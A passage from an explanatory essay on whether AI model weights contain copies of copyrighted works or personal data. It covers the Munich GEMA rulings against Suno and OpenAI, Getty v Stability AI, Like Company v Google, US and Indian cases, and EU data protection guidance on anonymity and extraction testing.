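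Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA had claimed only that the parameters held six songs, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. All six songs are hits, so the capacity argument fails for them, as it does for bestselling novels.

#### Open-ended and steering prompts

Suno's main factual defence was that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by entering 338 prompts with full lyrics. In response, the court distinguished open-ended prompts, which leave the disputed part of the work to the model, from steering prompts, which contain evaluative or suggestive instructions that push the model towards a particular result. A prompt that described the original tune would presumably count as steering.

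The judges considered GEMA's prompts open-ended. Lyrics constrain a melody a little, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but the same words fit many tunes. If the model still produced the original melody, the melody must have come from its weights.

They also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. This is right about the model, but whoever picks out the matching track adds a little information, at most log₂ 176, or about 7.5 bits, for choosing one output from 176. A 20-note melody with only four plausible choices for each note contains 40 bits, and the chance of matching it by luck in 176 attempts would be about one in six billion.

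Real pop melodies are more predictable than that, and the court required a recognisable resemblance, not an exact match. A better check would be to run the same kind of prompt on songs released after Suno trained the model and count the accidental resemblances, as researchers do with unseen text. The court decided that one matching output per song was enough and refused to appoint an expert, since Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation. That is a normal way to decide a civil case, but it makes the judgment weak evidence about any other model.

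#### Offering the model to the public

The most unusual holding is that Suno infringed merely by offering the model. GEMA had first relied on the right of making available, which covers works that people can access at a place and time they choose. That claim failed because a user who may need 176 prompts to get the song cannot really choose when to hear it.

The claim succeeded under a broader right of communication to the public. On this view, a company that offers a model holds the memorized songs ready for retrieval and infringes as soon as people can use the interface, even if nobody retrieves a song. The number of attempts, which had defeated the other claim, hardly mattered here. That difference is awkward, although the two rights do have different conditions. The service was open to anyone who registered and drew 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so even a rare output would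 reach some of them.

Suno argued that it was only an intermediary. The court held it directly liable because its model had both memorized the songs and produced them in response to open-ended prompts. If a song appeared only in response to a steering prompt, a court would have to decide separately whether the company had played a central role and acted intentionally. The ease of extraction therefore affects liability for offering a model, even in a court that treats the weights as a copy. Lawyers now have a strong reason to dispute whether a prompt was open-ended or steering.

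The EU's exemption for companies that host their users' content did not help Suno either, because its own model had generated the songs.

#### How far the data mining exception goes

The judges agreed that the exception applies to generative AI in principle. It covers the copies an analysis needs, such as format conversions and back-ups of the training collection. As in the OpenAI case, they held that it does not cover works that remain in the model. They refused to extend it by analogy because authors receive no payment under the exception, and extending it would leave them unprotected.

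Suno would have lost the exception anyway, because it had no lawful access to the files. YouTube lets people listen to the songs but uses the Rolling Cipher to stop them from downloading the files. Suno also pointed to its compliance with the EU's AI Act, but the court said that a duty to publish a summary of training data does not replace a licence.

The court also said that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This remark could matter more than the rest of the judgment. Taken literally, it could remove the exception from most large language models because they have memorized a few famous works. A narrower rule, making developers liable only for the works their models have memorized, would have been enough to decide the case for GEMA.

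The judgment was not final when Conventus Law described it. Suno could appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal, and looked likely to challenge the memorization standard, the 176 prompts and the court's power to rule on training in the United States. That power rested on a special rule for collecting societies, which an individual songwriter could not use. It is also unclear whether an American court would enforce the order.

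### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London ruled on 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich judgment. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Stability AI had trained the model outside Britain, so the judge's copyright ruling concerned the finished model. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy", a term in British copyright law for an article that people may not import or distribute.

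The judge accepted the experts' account that models of this kind learn statistical patterns and do not store their training images. One piece of evidence was that the training collection took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one.

British law counts electronic storage in any medium, including the cloud, as copying, so the weights could be an infringing copy even though they are intangible. But the judge held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. The judge relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures, so they were not an infringing copy, even if copying had taken place during training.

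Getty had not argued that the model's weights contained copies of its works. The judge accepted that memorization can happen, for instance with watermarks that appear on a great many training images, but Taylor Wessing's summary quotes a finding of "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized'". Getty argued that copying during training was enough to make the model an infringing copy, whereas GEMA argued that it could extract particular works from the model in its case.

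Taylor Wessing's reading of the first Munich case is that the Munich and London courts took comparable approaches, and that the results differ because of what each claimant proved. This is more convincing than the view of journalists who have treated the rulings as a direct conflict. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in a British journalists' union newsletter, said that the Suno judgment "directly contradicted" the London ruling. The claimant's proof matters because the size of the file does not establish whether the model stored a particular picture. At 3.44 gigabytes, the file is far too small to hold the whole collection, but it could hold more than 30,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each.

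The courts still disagree on how to describe what a model does. The London judge treated learning statistics as an alternative to storing a work, while the Munich judges said that the description doesn't matter if the model can reproduce the work. A British claimant with good evidence that their work can be extracted from a model would force a court to choose between these views. In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which would let the Court of Appeal reconsider whether a model has to contain a work to be an infringing copy of it.

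### Objections to the Munich rulings

Several scholars think the Munich court misunderstood training. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio, Guadamuz and several colleagues (2026) argue that training encodes statistical patterns and not protected expression. Google funded their study, but the argument is probably right for most training text, because models retain so little of the average document. The Munich court accepted the same distinction, however, and found on the evidence that the models had kept more than patterns of these songs, and a general account of training can't show that a model has not memorized a specific song such as "Forever Young".

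Another objection is that producing a work as output does not prove the model contained it. The user chooses the prompt and may supply much of the answer in it, so a matching output could owe as much to the prompt as to the weights. This is a fair criticism when the prompt is long or carefully chosen. It has less force against the OpenAI ruling, where simple requests returned long stretches of lyrics, and the Suno court tried to address it by distinguishing open-ended prompts from steering ones. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts applying American law will also consider whether a work is easy to extract.

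Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. The Munich court answered that people can perceive it with technical help, as with an MP3. But if any amount of help were acceptable, a model would count as containing almost anything, because with enough attempts it will eventually produce almost anything. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the court's theory as depending on whether the model can regenerate protected content on request, so the meaning of "on request" matters a great deal. Content regenerated within four attempts probably qualifies. When it took 176 attempts, the same judges gave different answers under different rights.

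Another complaint is that the ruling is unfair to developers, who may not know what a model has memorized until somebody extracts it. The court placed that risk on the company. Developers have some control over memorization, and although they cannot check a model against every song ever written, they could test famous works, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

The intellectual property blog IPKat suggests that the debate over memorization is "possibly inflated", because incidental copies made during training are already copies. A copyright owner who can sue over the training has little need to prove what the weights contain. But Stability AI trained outside Britain, and Suno trained in the United States. When a company trains abroad and brings only the finished model into a country, the owner may be able to sue there only over the weights and the outputs.

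### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice began with a story about dolphins. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, and in July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article had no pool in it. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

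Like Company sued Google in Budapest over both Gemini's training and its answers. It relied on press publishers' related right to control the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) called the link between the training issue and the facts "spurious at best".

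At the March 2026 hearing, Google's lawyers told the judges that Gemini does not store or reproduce protected articles, according to Preiss's *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (2026). In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz, who opposes treating weights as copies, criticized Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's questions at the hearing and called one line of questioning "particularly problematic".

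On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, advised the Court not to answer the training questions. He wrote that they were hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discussed them, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that on hypothetical matters he sometimes gives only a "provisional view", which he may refine in later cases.

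Advocate General Szpunar's general conclusion on training favours developers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the data mining exception generally permits developers to use protected works to train a language model. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection, and they must respect an owner's opt-out. For online material the opt-out must be machine-readable, and Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs should leave alone on a website. Suno's downloads from YouTube would also breach the first limit.

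Szpunar discusses the finished model separately, in a part of the opinion headed "The trained model in itself", which follows a part on training and the stages before it. Both parts fall under a broader heading in which he states that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. That heading does not establish whether the weights contain a copy, and the conclusion on training in the press release does not mention the trained model. The Munich court also distinguished training from the finished model. It accepted that the exception covers copies made for training, but held that it does not cover works left in the weights. A company that cited Szpunar's conclusion on training as a defence to a memorization claim would therefore not be addressing whether the model contains a copy.

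Szpunar's view that training is generally permitted is in tension with the statement in the Munich Suno judgment that would exclude all training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization. If the Court of Justice adopted his view, that statement would be hard to defend as worded.

He advised the judges to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can search the web and build an answer from the pages it retrieves, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The article then comes from the publisher's website at the time of the request, so a court can rule on the answer without deciding what is in the weights. Under his proposal, infringement depends on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs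 the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, which seems right because most of its details were invented.

Under Szpunar's approach, a provider would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against them. It would generally infringe the right of making available when an article's wording appeared systematically in answers to questions about that article. This test is much harder to meet than the one in the Suno ruling, where opening the interface was enough. The cases don't strictly conflict, because they concern different rights and different technology, but effective safeguards count in a company's favour under Szpunar's approach and not under the Munich court's treatment of the weights.

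The opinion does not bind the Court, but AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that the judges usually follow such advice and should rule within about six months. Verfassungsblog (July 2025) called it reasonable to argue that a model may itself be a copy, but predicted that the Court would probably set that question aside. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will set it aside, and the Court will not rule on memorized works until a case like GEMA's reaches it.

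## What counts as a copy in American and Indian law, and in legal scholarship

In 1976, Congress defined a copy in American copyright law as a material object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from that object, either directly or with the aid of a machine. A videotape therefore qualifies, even though people need a machine to watch the film on it.

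### Random output and the American definition

A model's weights easily meet most of the definition of a copy. They are stored on a physical drive and stay the same as long as the company keeps the file, so they are stable enough to count as fixed. It is harder to decide whether people can reproduce a work from them when the output is partly random.

Suppose a model has memorized a chapter of 5,000 tokens and gives every correct token a probability of 0.999. A sampler that always picks the most likely token prints the whole chapter every time. One that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities prints it without an error about once in 150 attempts, because 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.0067. Both samplers are machines, and the statute doesn't specify which one a judge should consider.

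For a work stored this firmly, the randomness hardly matters, because a typical attempt would still reproduce several hundred tokens before the first error, and that could be enough for infringement. The problem is serious for works that the model stores more weakly, where a passage might appear once in a million or a trillion attempts.

The newsletter Writers Bloc argues that fifty years of case law doesn't fit AI models, because earlier technologies, such as MP3s and video games, gave the same output every time. That is only partly true of video games. In 1982 a federal appeals court held that the arcade game *Scramble* was "fixed" for copyright purposes, even though the screen looked different each time someone played, because much of the picture and sound repeated from one game to the next. A model that produces a passage once in a million attempts repeats it far less often than *Scramble*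 repeated its images and sounds.

Judges also can't simply follow the statute's wording. It counts a work as fixed only if the author made or authorised the recording, so read literally, it would not treat any pirated copy as a copy. Writers Bloc points out that courts have ignored this requirement for decades.

### American rulings on trained models

The first American plaintiffs to challenge the models themselves called them derivative works rather than copies. A derivative work adapts an earlier one, as a translation or a film version does. Artists made this claim about an image generator in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman made it about Meta's language models in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The theory was attractive because it treated a model as an adaptation of any work in its training data, so plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the model had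 retained anything.

Judges rejected this theory in both cases. According to the newsletter article *the rare bug is an existential threat*, the judge in *Kadrey* said the claim would mean that someone who put the LLaMA model next to Silverman's book would find them similar, and added, "That makes my head explode." The result seems right, since a model retains almost nothing of most of the texts in its training data. But Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that these rulings rejected only the claim that a model is by definition a derivative work of everything it was trained on. They did not decide whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized.

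The artists in *Andersen* came back with a claim closer to that question, alleging that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of their pictures. They relied on a statement by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 the judge allowed the claim to proceed. He held that the pictures might exist in the model as mathematical representations, and that this didn't defeat the claim at that stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The chief executive's statement can't be literally true, because no known method compresses arbitrary pictures 50,000 times and then restores them, so the artists would still have to prove that the model had stored their own works.

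In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of their books. He still held that the training was fair use, the flexible American exception for uses such as criticism and research. He wrote that if training reasonably required "copies within the LLM or otherwise", those copies served a transformative use. The Delhi High Court quotes this passage in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave anyone infringing text, and the judge said that such outputs would have made it a different case. So in the United States, a finding that a model's weights contain a copy would not automatically make the developer liable, and whether fair use applies might still depend on the outputs.

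The 2025 ruling in *Kadrey* also excused the training as fair use, after both sides presented evidence of how much the models had memorized. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the Llama models repeat their training data, and could not get more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of any of them. The plaintiffs' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the model that reproduced the most text. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way. Later measurements support that conclusion for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, of which the models had stored almost nothing. The plaintiffs' evidence of memorization would have been much stronger if J.K. Rowling had been one of them.

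In its 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office concluded that a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has retained or memorized a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. In that case, people who later copy the weights could also infringe, even if they had no part in the training. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the Office did not accept the industry's broad claim to fair use, and that the Trump administration soon afterwards fired the official who wrote the report. The report does not bind the courts. More than a hundred US copyright suits over generative AI were pending in August 2026, and Lemley and Cooper wrote that no US court had yet addressed whether a model is a copy.

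### ANI v OpenAI

India's Copyright Act is more explicit about electronic storage. Since 1994, the right to reproduce a literary work has included "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, relied on this when it sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over both the storage of its articles for training and ChatGPT's answers. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the trial. His findings are provisional and do not bind the court that decides the case.

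He sided with ANI on the meaning of storage. He held that the Act does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and that the purpose of storing a work does not affect whether storing it is a reproduction. OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's articles at least temporarily, so it needed an exception.

He found one in the fair dealing provision, which covers "private or personal use, including research". In his view, a company's use can be private, and research now includes machine learning. He also considered the use fair, because OpenAI had used the articles only for training, ChatGPT's answers did not replace ANI's news service, and the technology benefited the public.

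#### Storage in the model

ANI and OpenAI separately disputed whether the finished model contained the articles. ANI argued that tokens are just a numerical version of the text, that the model keeps the resulting values, and that nobody can remove an article once the model has been trained on it. A group of digital news publishers supporting ANI pointed to the words "any medium" and said it made no difference that people couldn't read the numbers. OpenAI answered that a trained model has no access to its training data, and compared what the model had learned to a dictionary.

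The judge left the choice between these accounts for trial, provisionally declining to accept that OpenAI permanently stores ANI's works in order to reproduce them. If ANI proves at trial that the weights store its works, it will already have a provisional ruling that electronic storage of any duration is reproduction. It would not have to argue about what "transitory" means, as an American plaintiff might.

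ANI lost this point largely because of its evidence. The court treated it as undisputed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in April 2022 and GPT-4o in April 2024. The articles in ANI's examples appeared in August and September 2024. The models could not have memorized articles published after their training, so ChatGPT had probably looked them up on the web, as Gemini did with the Hungarian dolphin story. GEMA had avoided this problem in Munich by excluding online search from its test. ANI could have done the same, using articles from 2021.

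The judge's view of ANI's prompts is less convincing. He called them adversarial because they were detailed and repeated and used the word "exactly", and he contrasted them with the simple requests in the Munich lyrics case. A long prompt can give away part of the answer, but asking for an article's exact text, even repeatedly, supplies none of its words. A week later, the Munich court held in the Suno case that repeating a prompt does not steer a model. The disagreement made little difference in Delhi because ANI's prompts had not produced anything close to its articles.

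The ruling is also less favourable to OpenAI than the result suggests. Justice Bansal considered the use private because only the models could access the stored articles, and he considered it fair partly because ANI had not shown that the models reproduced any article. Proof of memorization at trial would weaken both findings. The fair dealing provision can also cover permanent storage, but it would be hard to call the use private if any ChatGPT user could retrieve the articles.

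#### The request for deletion

ANI had asked the court to order OpenAI to delete ANI's works "held and stored in whatever form". OpenAI objected that this would give ANI the final remedy before the trial and would conflict with a duty under American law to preserve training data. Justice Bansal noted that ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money could compensate ANI. ANI itself argued that nobody can remove an article from a trained model. If that is correct and the articles are in the weights, OpenAI could comply with the request only by deleting the models.

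*Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the court issued notice to OpenAI on ANI's appeal on 15 September 2026. ANI argues that India has fair dealing, not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Fair dealing applies only to the purposes listed in the Act, whereas fair use has no fixed list. Justice Bansal accepted that the American test does not apply in India, but he quoted both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to support his finding on fairness.

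### Cooper and Grimmelmann on memorized works

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that under American law, a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, because the work is fixed in the weights and a machine can retrieve it. It doesn't matter that the weights are numbers that look nothing like prose, since the same is true of any text file on a disk.

They also answer the common comparison between a model and a video recorder, which can copy any film but is not itself a copy of one. A recorder works equally well with every tape, but a model reproduces some works much better than others, as the scores for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show. That difference has to come from the weights.

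The problem with their position is its breadth. They ask whether it is possible to reconstruct the text from the model, and the answer depends almost entirely on what "possible" means. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* by one measure, but a tester could realistically extract only a small part of it. A judge could reasonably say that nobody can reproduce the other memorized passages from the model, even though the statistics show that it stored them.

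A model can be a copy without infringing copyright, and Cooper and Grimmelmann don't claim otherwise. The developer may have a licence or a fair use defence.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will read the definition more practically and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in the output. They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but consider it the most likely outcome under the current statute. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

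Cooper, who wrote the essay with Grimmelmann, also co-wrote this article. The two works are compatible up to a point, because the essay is about what the definition covers and the article is about how judges will probably apply it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues took an intermediate position in their study of 200 books, suggesting that a model that has memorized all or much of a work nearly word for word "may be" an infringing copy or derivative work.

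The prediction fits the decisions so far fairly well. The *Kadrey* judge asked whether anyone could use Llama to read the books. The Munich court stressed that simple requests had produced the lyrics, and the Delhi court counted ANI's elaborate prompts against it. None of these courts was applying the American definition of a copy to model weights, so the decisions support the prediction only indirectly, but they suggest that judges care how hard the claimant had to work to extract the text.

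Applying the test would be harder, because a work can be easy to extract from the weights but hard to extract from the finished product. If the judge tested the product, a company could switch on a filter and its weights would no longer count as containing a copy, which is a strange result under a definition that concerns a material object. Testing the weights without filters would avoid this result and is probably the better reading of the statute, but the judge would still have to choose a sampler, a prompt length and a number of attempts.

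A test based on ease of extraction also rewards developers as much for hiding a work as for removing it. That may not matter to a novelist worried about lost sales, because a book that nobody can extract from a model doesn't compete with the copies sold in shops.

### The case against treating memorization as copying

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. They are clearly right. A model that can recite the King James Bible has memorized it without infringing anyone's copyright. A model could also infringe a novel's copyright without repeating a single sentence, by writing a new story that closely follows its characters and plot. Copyright protects such a novel broadly, but a factual news report gets thin protection, mostly against close copying of its wording.

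They claim, more controversially, that extracting a work from a model does not prove that the model holds a copy. One example is an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The file contains all the information in the original document, but arguably it isn't a copy, because nobody can read it. They conclude that courts should consider the retrieval of a work, not just the presence of its information.

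This is a good argument against a very broad reading of Cooper and Grimmelmann, but it doesn't show that weights never contain copies. Researchers have regenerated almost the whole of *Harry Potter* from a model's weights, so they already have the key to that book. The encrypted file is a better analogy for the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that no practical number of attempts would extract. The example therefore supports something close to Lemley and Cooper's test.

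Haviv and colleagues also object that extraction relies on what the researcher already knows. They compare it to recovering a deleted file with special tools, and to experiments that reconstruct pictures from scans of brain activity. In those experiments, the software has learned from many other pictures and fills in whatever the scan leaves unclear, so a convincing image doesn't prove that the brain contained a copy.

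The comparison with brain scans seems weak because the sampler that turns a model's probabilities into text contains no information about any book, so it can't fill in missing sentences. Everything has to come from the weights or the prompt, and tests on text outside the training data show how much the prompt contributes. The deleted file is a harder case because ordinary deletion often leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it. A court might well decide that such a file is still a copy for someone with the right software.

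They are more persuasive about the limits of the research. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who led some of the first extraction studies, has a similar concern. In *privacy copyright and generative models* (2025), he writes that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both for and against infringement, which worries him. He was studying privacy questions, such as whether an attacker could recover a patient's details from a hospital's model. One successful attack is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see copyrighted text. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing.

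#### The user's role

The argument also concerns users, who start the process, choose the prompt and may supply some of the text. Haviv and colleagues cite American decisions that a company is not directly liable merely because it owns a machine that other people use to copy. In one of them, the 2008 *Cablevision* case, the court held that customers, not the cable company, had made the recordings of television programmes stored on the company's servers.

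This helps to decide who is responsible for an output, but it is of little help with the weights. The dispute in *Cablevision* was about who had made the recordings on the servers, and nobody doubted that they were copies. When a model has memorized a book, the developer chose the training data and ran the training, and the text was in the weights before any user typed anything.

Haviv and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of infringement from a model's outputs. That would be enough for most disputes about chatbots, but it would not settle how to treat a model that contains a recoverable novel and has not yet produced it.

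### Liability without any output

If weights aren't a copy of a work, a developer whose model never outputs that work has to defend only the copies it made during training. If they are a copy, the developer also makes a new one each time it installs the model on another server. A company that publishes the weights would be distributing the work with every download, and the people who download them would be making copies too. American copyright law generally doesn't require intent, so a small business that downloaded a model in good faith could infringe without knowing what was in it, though it might have a fair use defence.

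The damages could be large but not necessarily ruinous. For registered works, an American court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many copies the defendant made. A developer whose model had memorized 1,000 registered novels would face between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books in its training collection, according to The Decoder, and that settlement didn't depend on what its models had memorized.

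### Orders to destroy a model

Destruction of the model would often be a more serious threat. At the end of a case, an American court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. If the weights are an infringing copy, this power covers the model, and the developer might have to train a new one. The *New York Times* has asked for such an order against OpenAI's models. In some privacy cases, regulators have already made companies delete models.

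The power also extends to moulds, master tapes and other articles that people can use to make infringing copies. If a chatbot had produced infringing passages, a court might be able to treat the model as equipment for making them, whether or not the weights were a copy. The definition of a copy therefore matters most when a model never outputs the work, because the owner has no infringing output to rely on.

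A judge does not have to use this power, and would have good reasons to hesitate before destroying a model with millions of users because it had memorized one song. Damages, a licence fee or a reliable filter might be a reasonable alternative. When Anthropic settled with the authors in *Bartz*, it agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. A developer could also offer to remove the work from the weights, if it could prove that the removal had worked. For an open-weight model, an order to destroy the developer's copy would not affect the copies that other people had already downloaded.

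## Personal data in model weights and the right to erasure

Copyright protects original expression, so it doesn't cover the private person's home address in Heron's weights, but data protection law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including a right to have it erased in certain circumstances. A company can erase an address from a customer database by deleting a row, but model weights have no such row. European authorities have also disagreed about whether weights contain personal data at all.

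### When information is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information can be false, trivial or already public, and it need not name the person. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has lawful means of identifying the user.

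To decide whether a person is identifiable, an authority considers all the means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Under *Breyer*, a method doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate effort. EU law therefore had a test based on how much effort it takes to extract information long before chatbots.

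The test fits models awkwardly, though. It was meant for cases where someone already has the information and has to work out whom it describes. When a model outputs the name and address of Heron's forum user together, the output already identifies the user, and the difficulty is extracting the information in the first place. Regulators have applied the same wording to extraction, which seems reasonable, but the Court of Justice has not yet confirmed this.

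### Hamburg's answer

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concluded that language models store no personal data. Its main argument is about tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A model receives the name "Mia Müller" as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the numerical relationships between these fragments. The model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the authority, this is a pattern in the language and contains no information about anyone called Mia Müller. The paper contrasted the fragments with vehicle identification numbers and exam answers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they refer to a particular person or that person's property.

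It follows that an organisation doesn't process personal data merely by storing a model on its server, and that nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, though people can still make requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It also follows that if the developer broke the law in training the model, an organisation that later uses it isn't responsible for that.

The argument that a model holds no personal data because no single token is about anybody would also apply to a word processor, which stores a name as separate numbers, one for each letter. That "ller" tends to follow "Mü" is a fact about German, but if a model reliably continues a person's full name and the words "lives at" with the right street and house number, its weights contain a fact about that person. The HmbBfDI also pointed out, correctly, that nobody can reconstruct the whole training collection from a model,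 but this doesn't rule out extracting one person's address.

The authority's argument about effort is better. It wrote that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, that attackers need the training data to check what they have found, and that bypassing protective measures could be a crime in Germany. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200. The authority replied that the $200 covered only 25 million queries, not the researchers' time, their expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of data.

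These facts are from 2024, and some are out of date. Ahmed and colleagues later got most of a novel from Gemini by asking for it. A person can also recognise her own address without having nine terabytes of data. But an old forum post may appear only once in the training data, so the effort argument may still be right for most private people.

Denmark's authority took the same view as Hamburg's and compared a model to a statistical report. The law firm VISCHER (2024) disagreed with Hamburg but also rejected the opposite blanket rule, under which people who unknowingly have a model on their computer could acquire data protection duties. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*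 (2025) argues from the same evidence that researchers should treat such models as personal data.

### The European Data Protection Board's answer

The Irish data protection authority, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national authorities, to settle whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB said that such models are not always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case.

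Some models can never be anonymous because they are designed to supply personal data. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and one designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. A general chatbot that can provide a politician's birthplace comes close to the second description, but the Board didn't say whether it fits.

Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the weights or get it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, including by people who were never supposed to have access.

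The words "for every person" make this test strict. A model trained on information about a million people fails if it readily gives out one person's details, even if nobody can recover anything about the others and the average risk is therefore tiny. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) points out that information about a single public figure could therefore prevent a whole model from being anonymous. On that reading, the model behind any large chatbot is probably not anonymous.

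The EDPB accepts that measures on outputs, such as filters, can make it harder to get personal data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights. It also expects less testing of a model that only a few employees can reach than of one open to the public. The company has to document its case for anonymity. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can treat that alone as a breach of the GDPR.

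The Board gave no figure for how unlikely extraction has to be, and any figure would depend on who is querying the model. A curious neighbour is unlikely to find an address that appears in one answer in a million, but a data broker that automates ten million queries probably will.

### How the French authority would test a model

France's data protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names and exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated records, individuals who stand out from the rest, or successful attacks on similar models. A language model trained on unedited web text has enough of these signs to need testing. Finding no warning signs doesn't prove that the model has memorized nothing.

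The developer then attacks its own model, beginning with the easiest methods. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical data is just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks and perhaps show that it isn't. It has a good reason to keep testing, because the precautions it needs depend on what an attacker could obtain.

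The guidance gives more weight to filters than the EDPB's opinion might suggest. If a company puts a model that contains personal data inside a system with strong protections, using that system may fall outside the GDPR, provided that tests show extraction through the system is very unlikely and users cannot access the weights. Heron could therefore be subject to the GDPR while a dentist's office that uses Heron Chat to draft letters would have no GDPR obligations for the personal data in the model. The Munich court did not give OpenAI or Suno a comparable exemption under copyright law.

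Under the French guidance, developers should also repeat their analysis as extraction techniques improve. If someone does extract personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new technique, but in serious cases the CNIL may still make it retrain or withdraw the model. This approach sensibly separates whether the model is anonymous from whether the developer is at fault.

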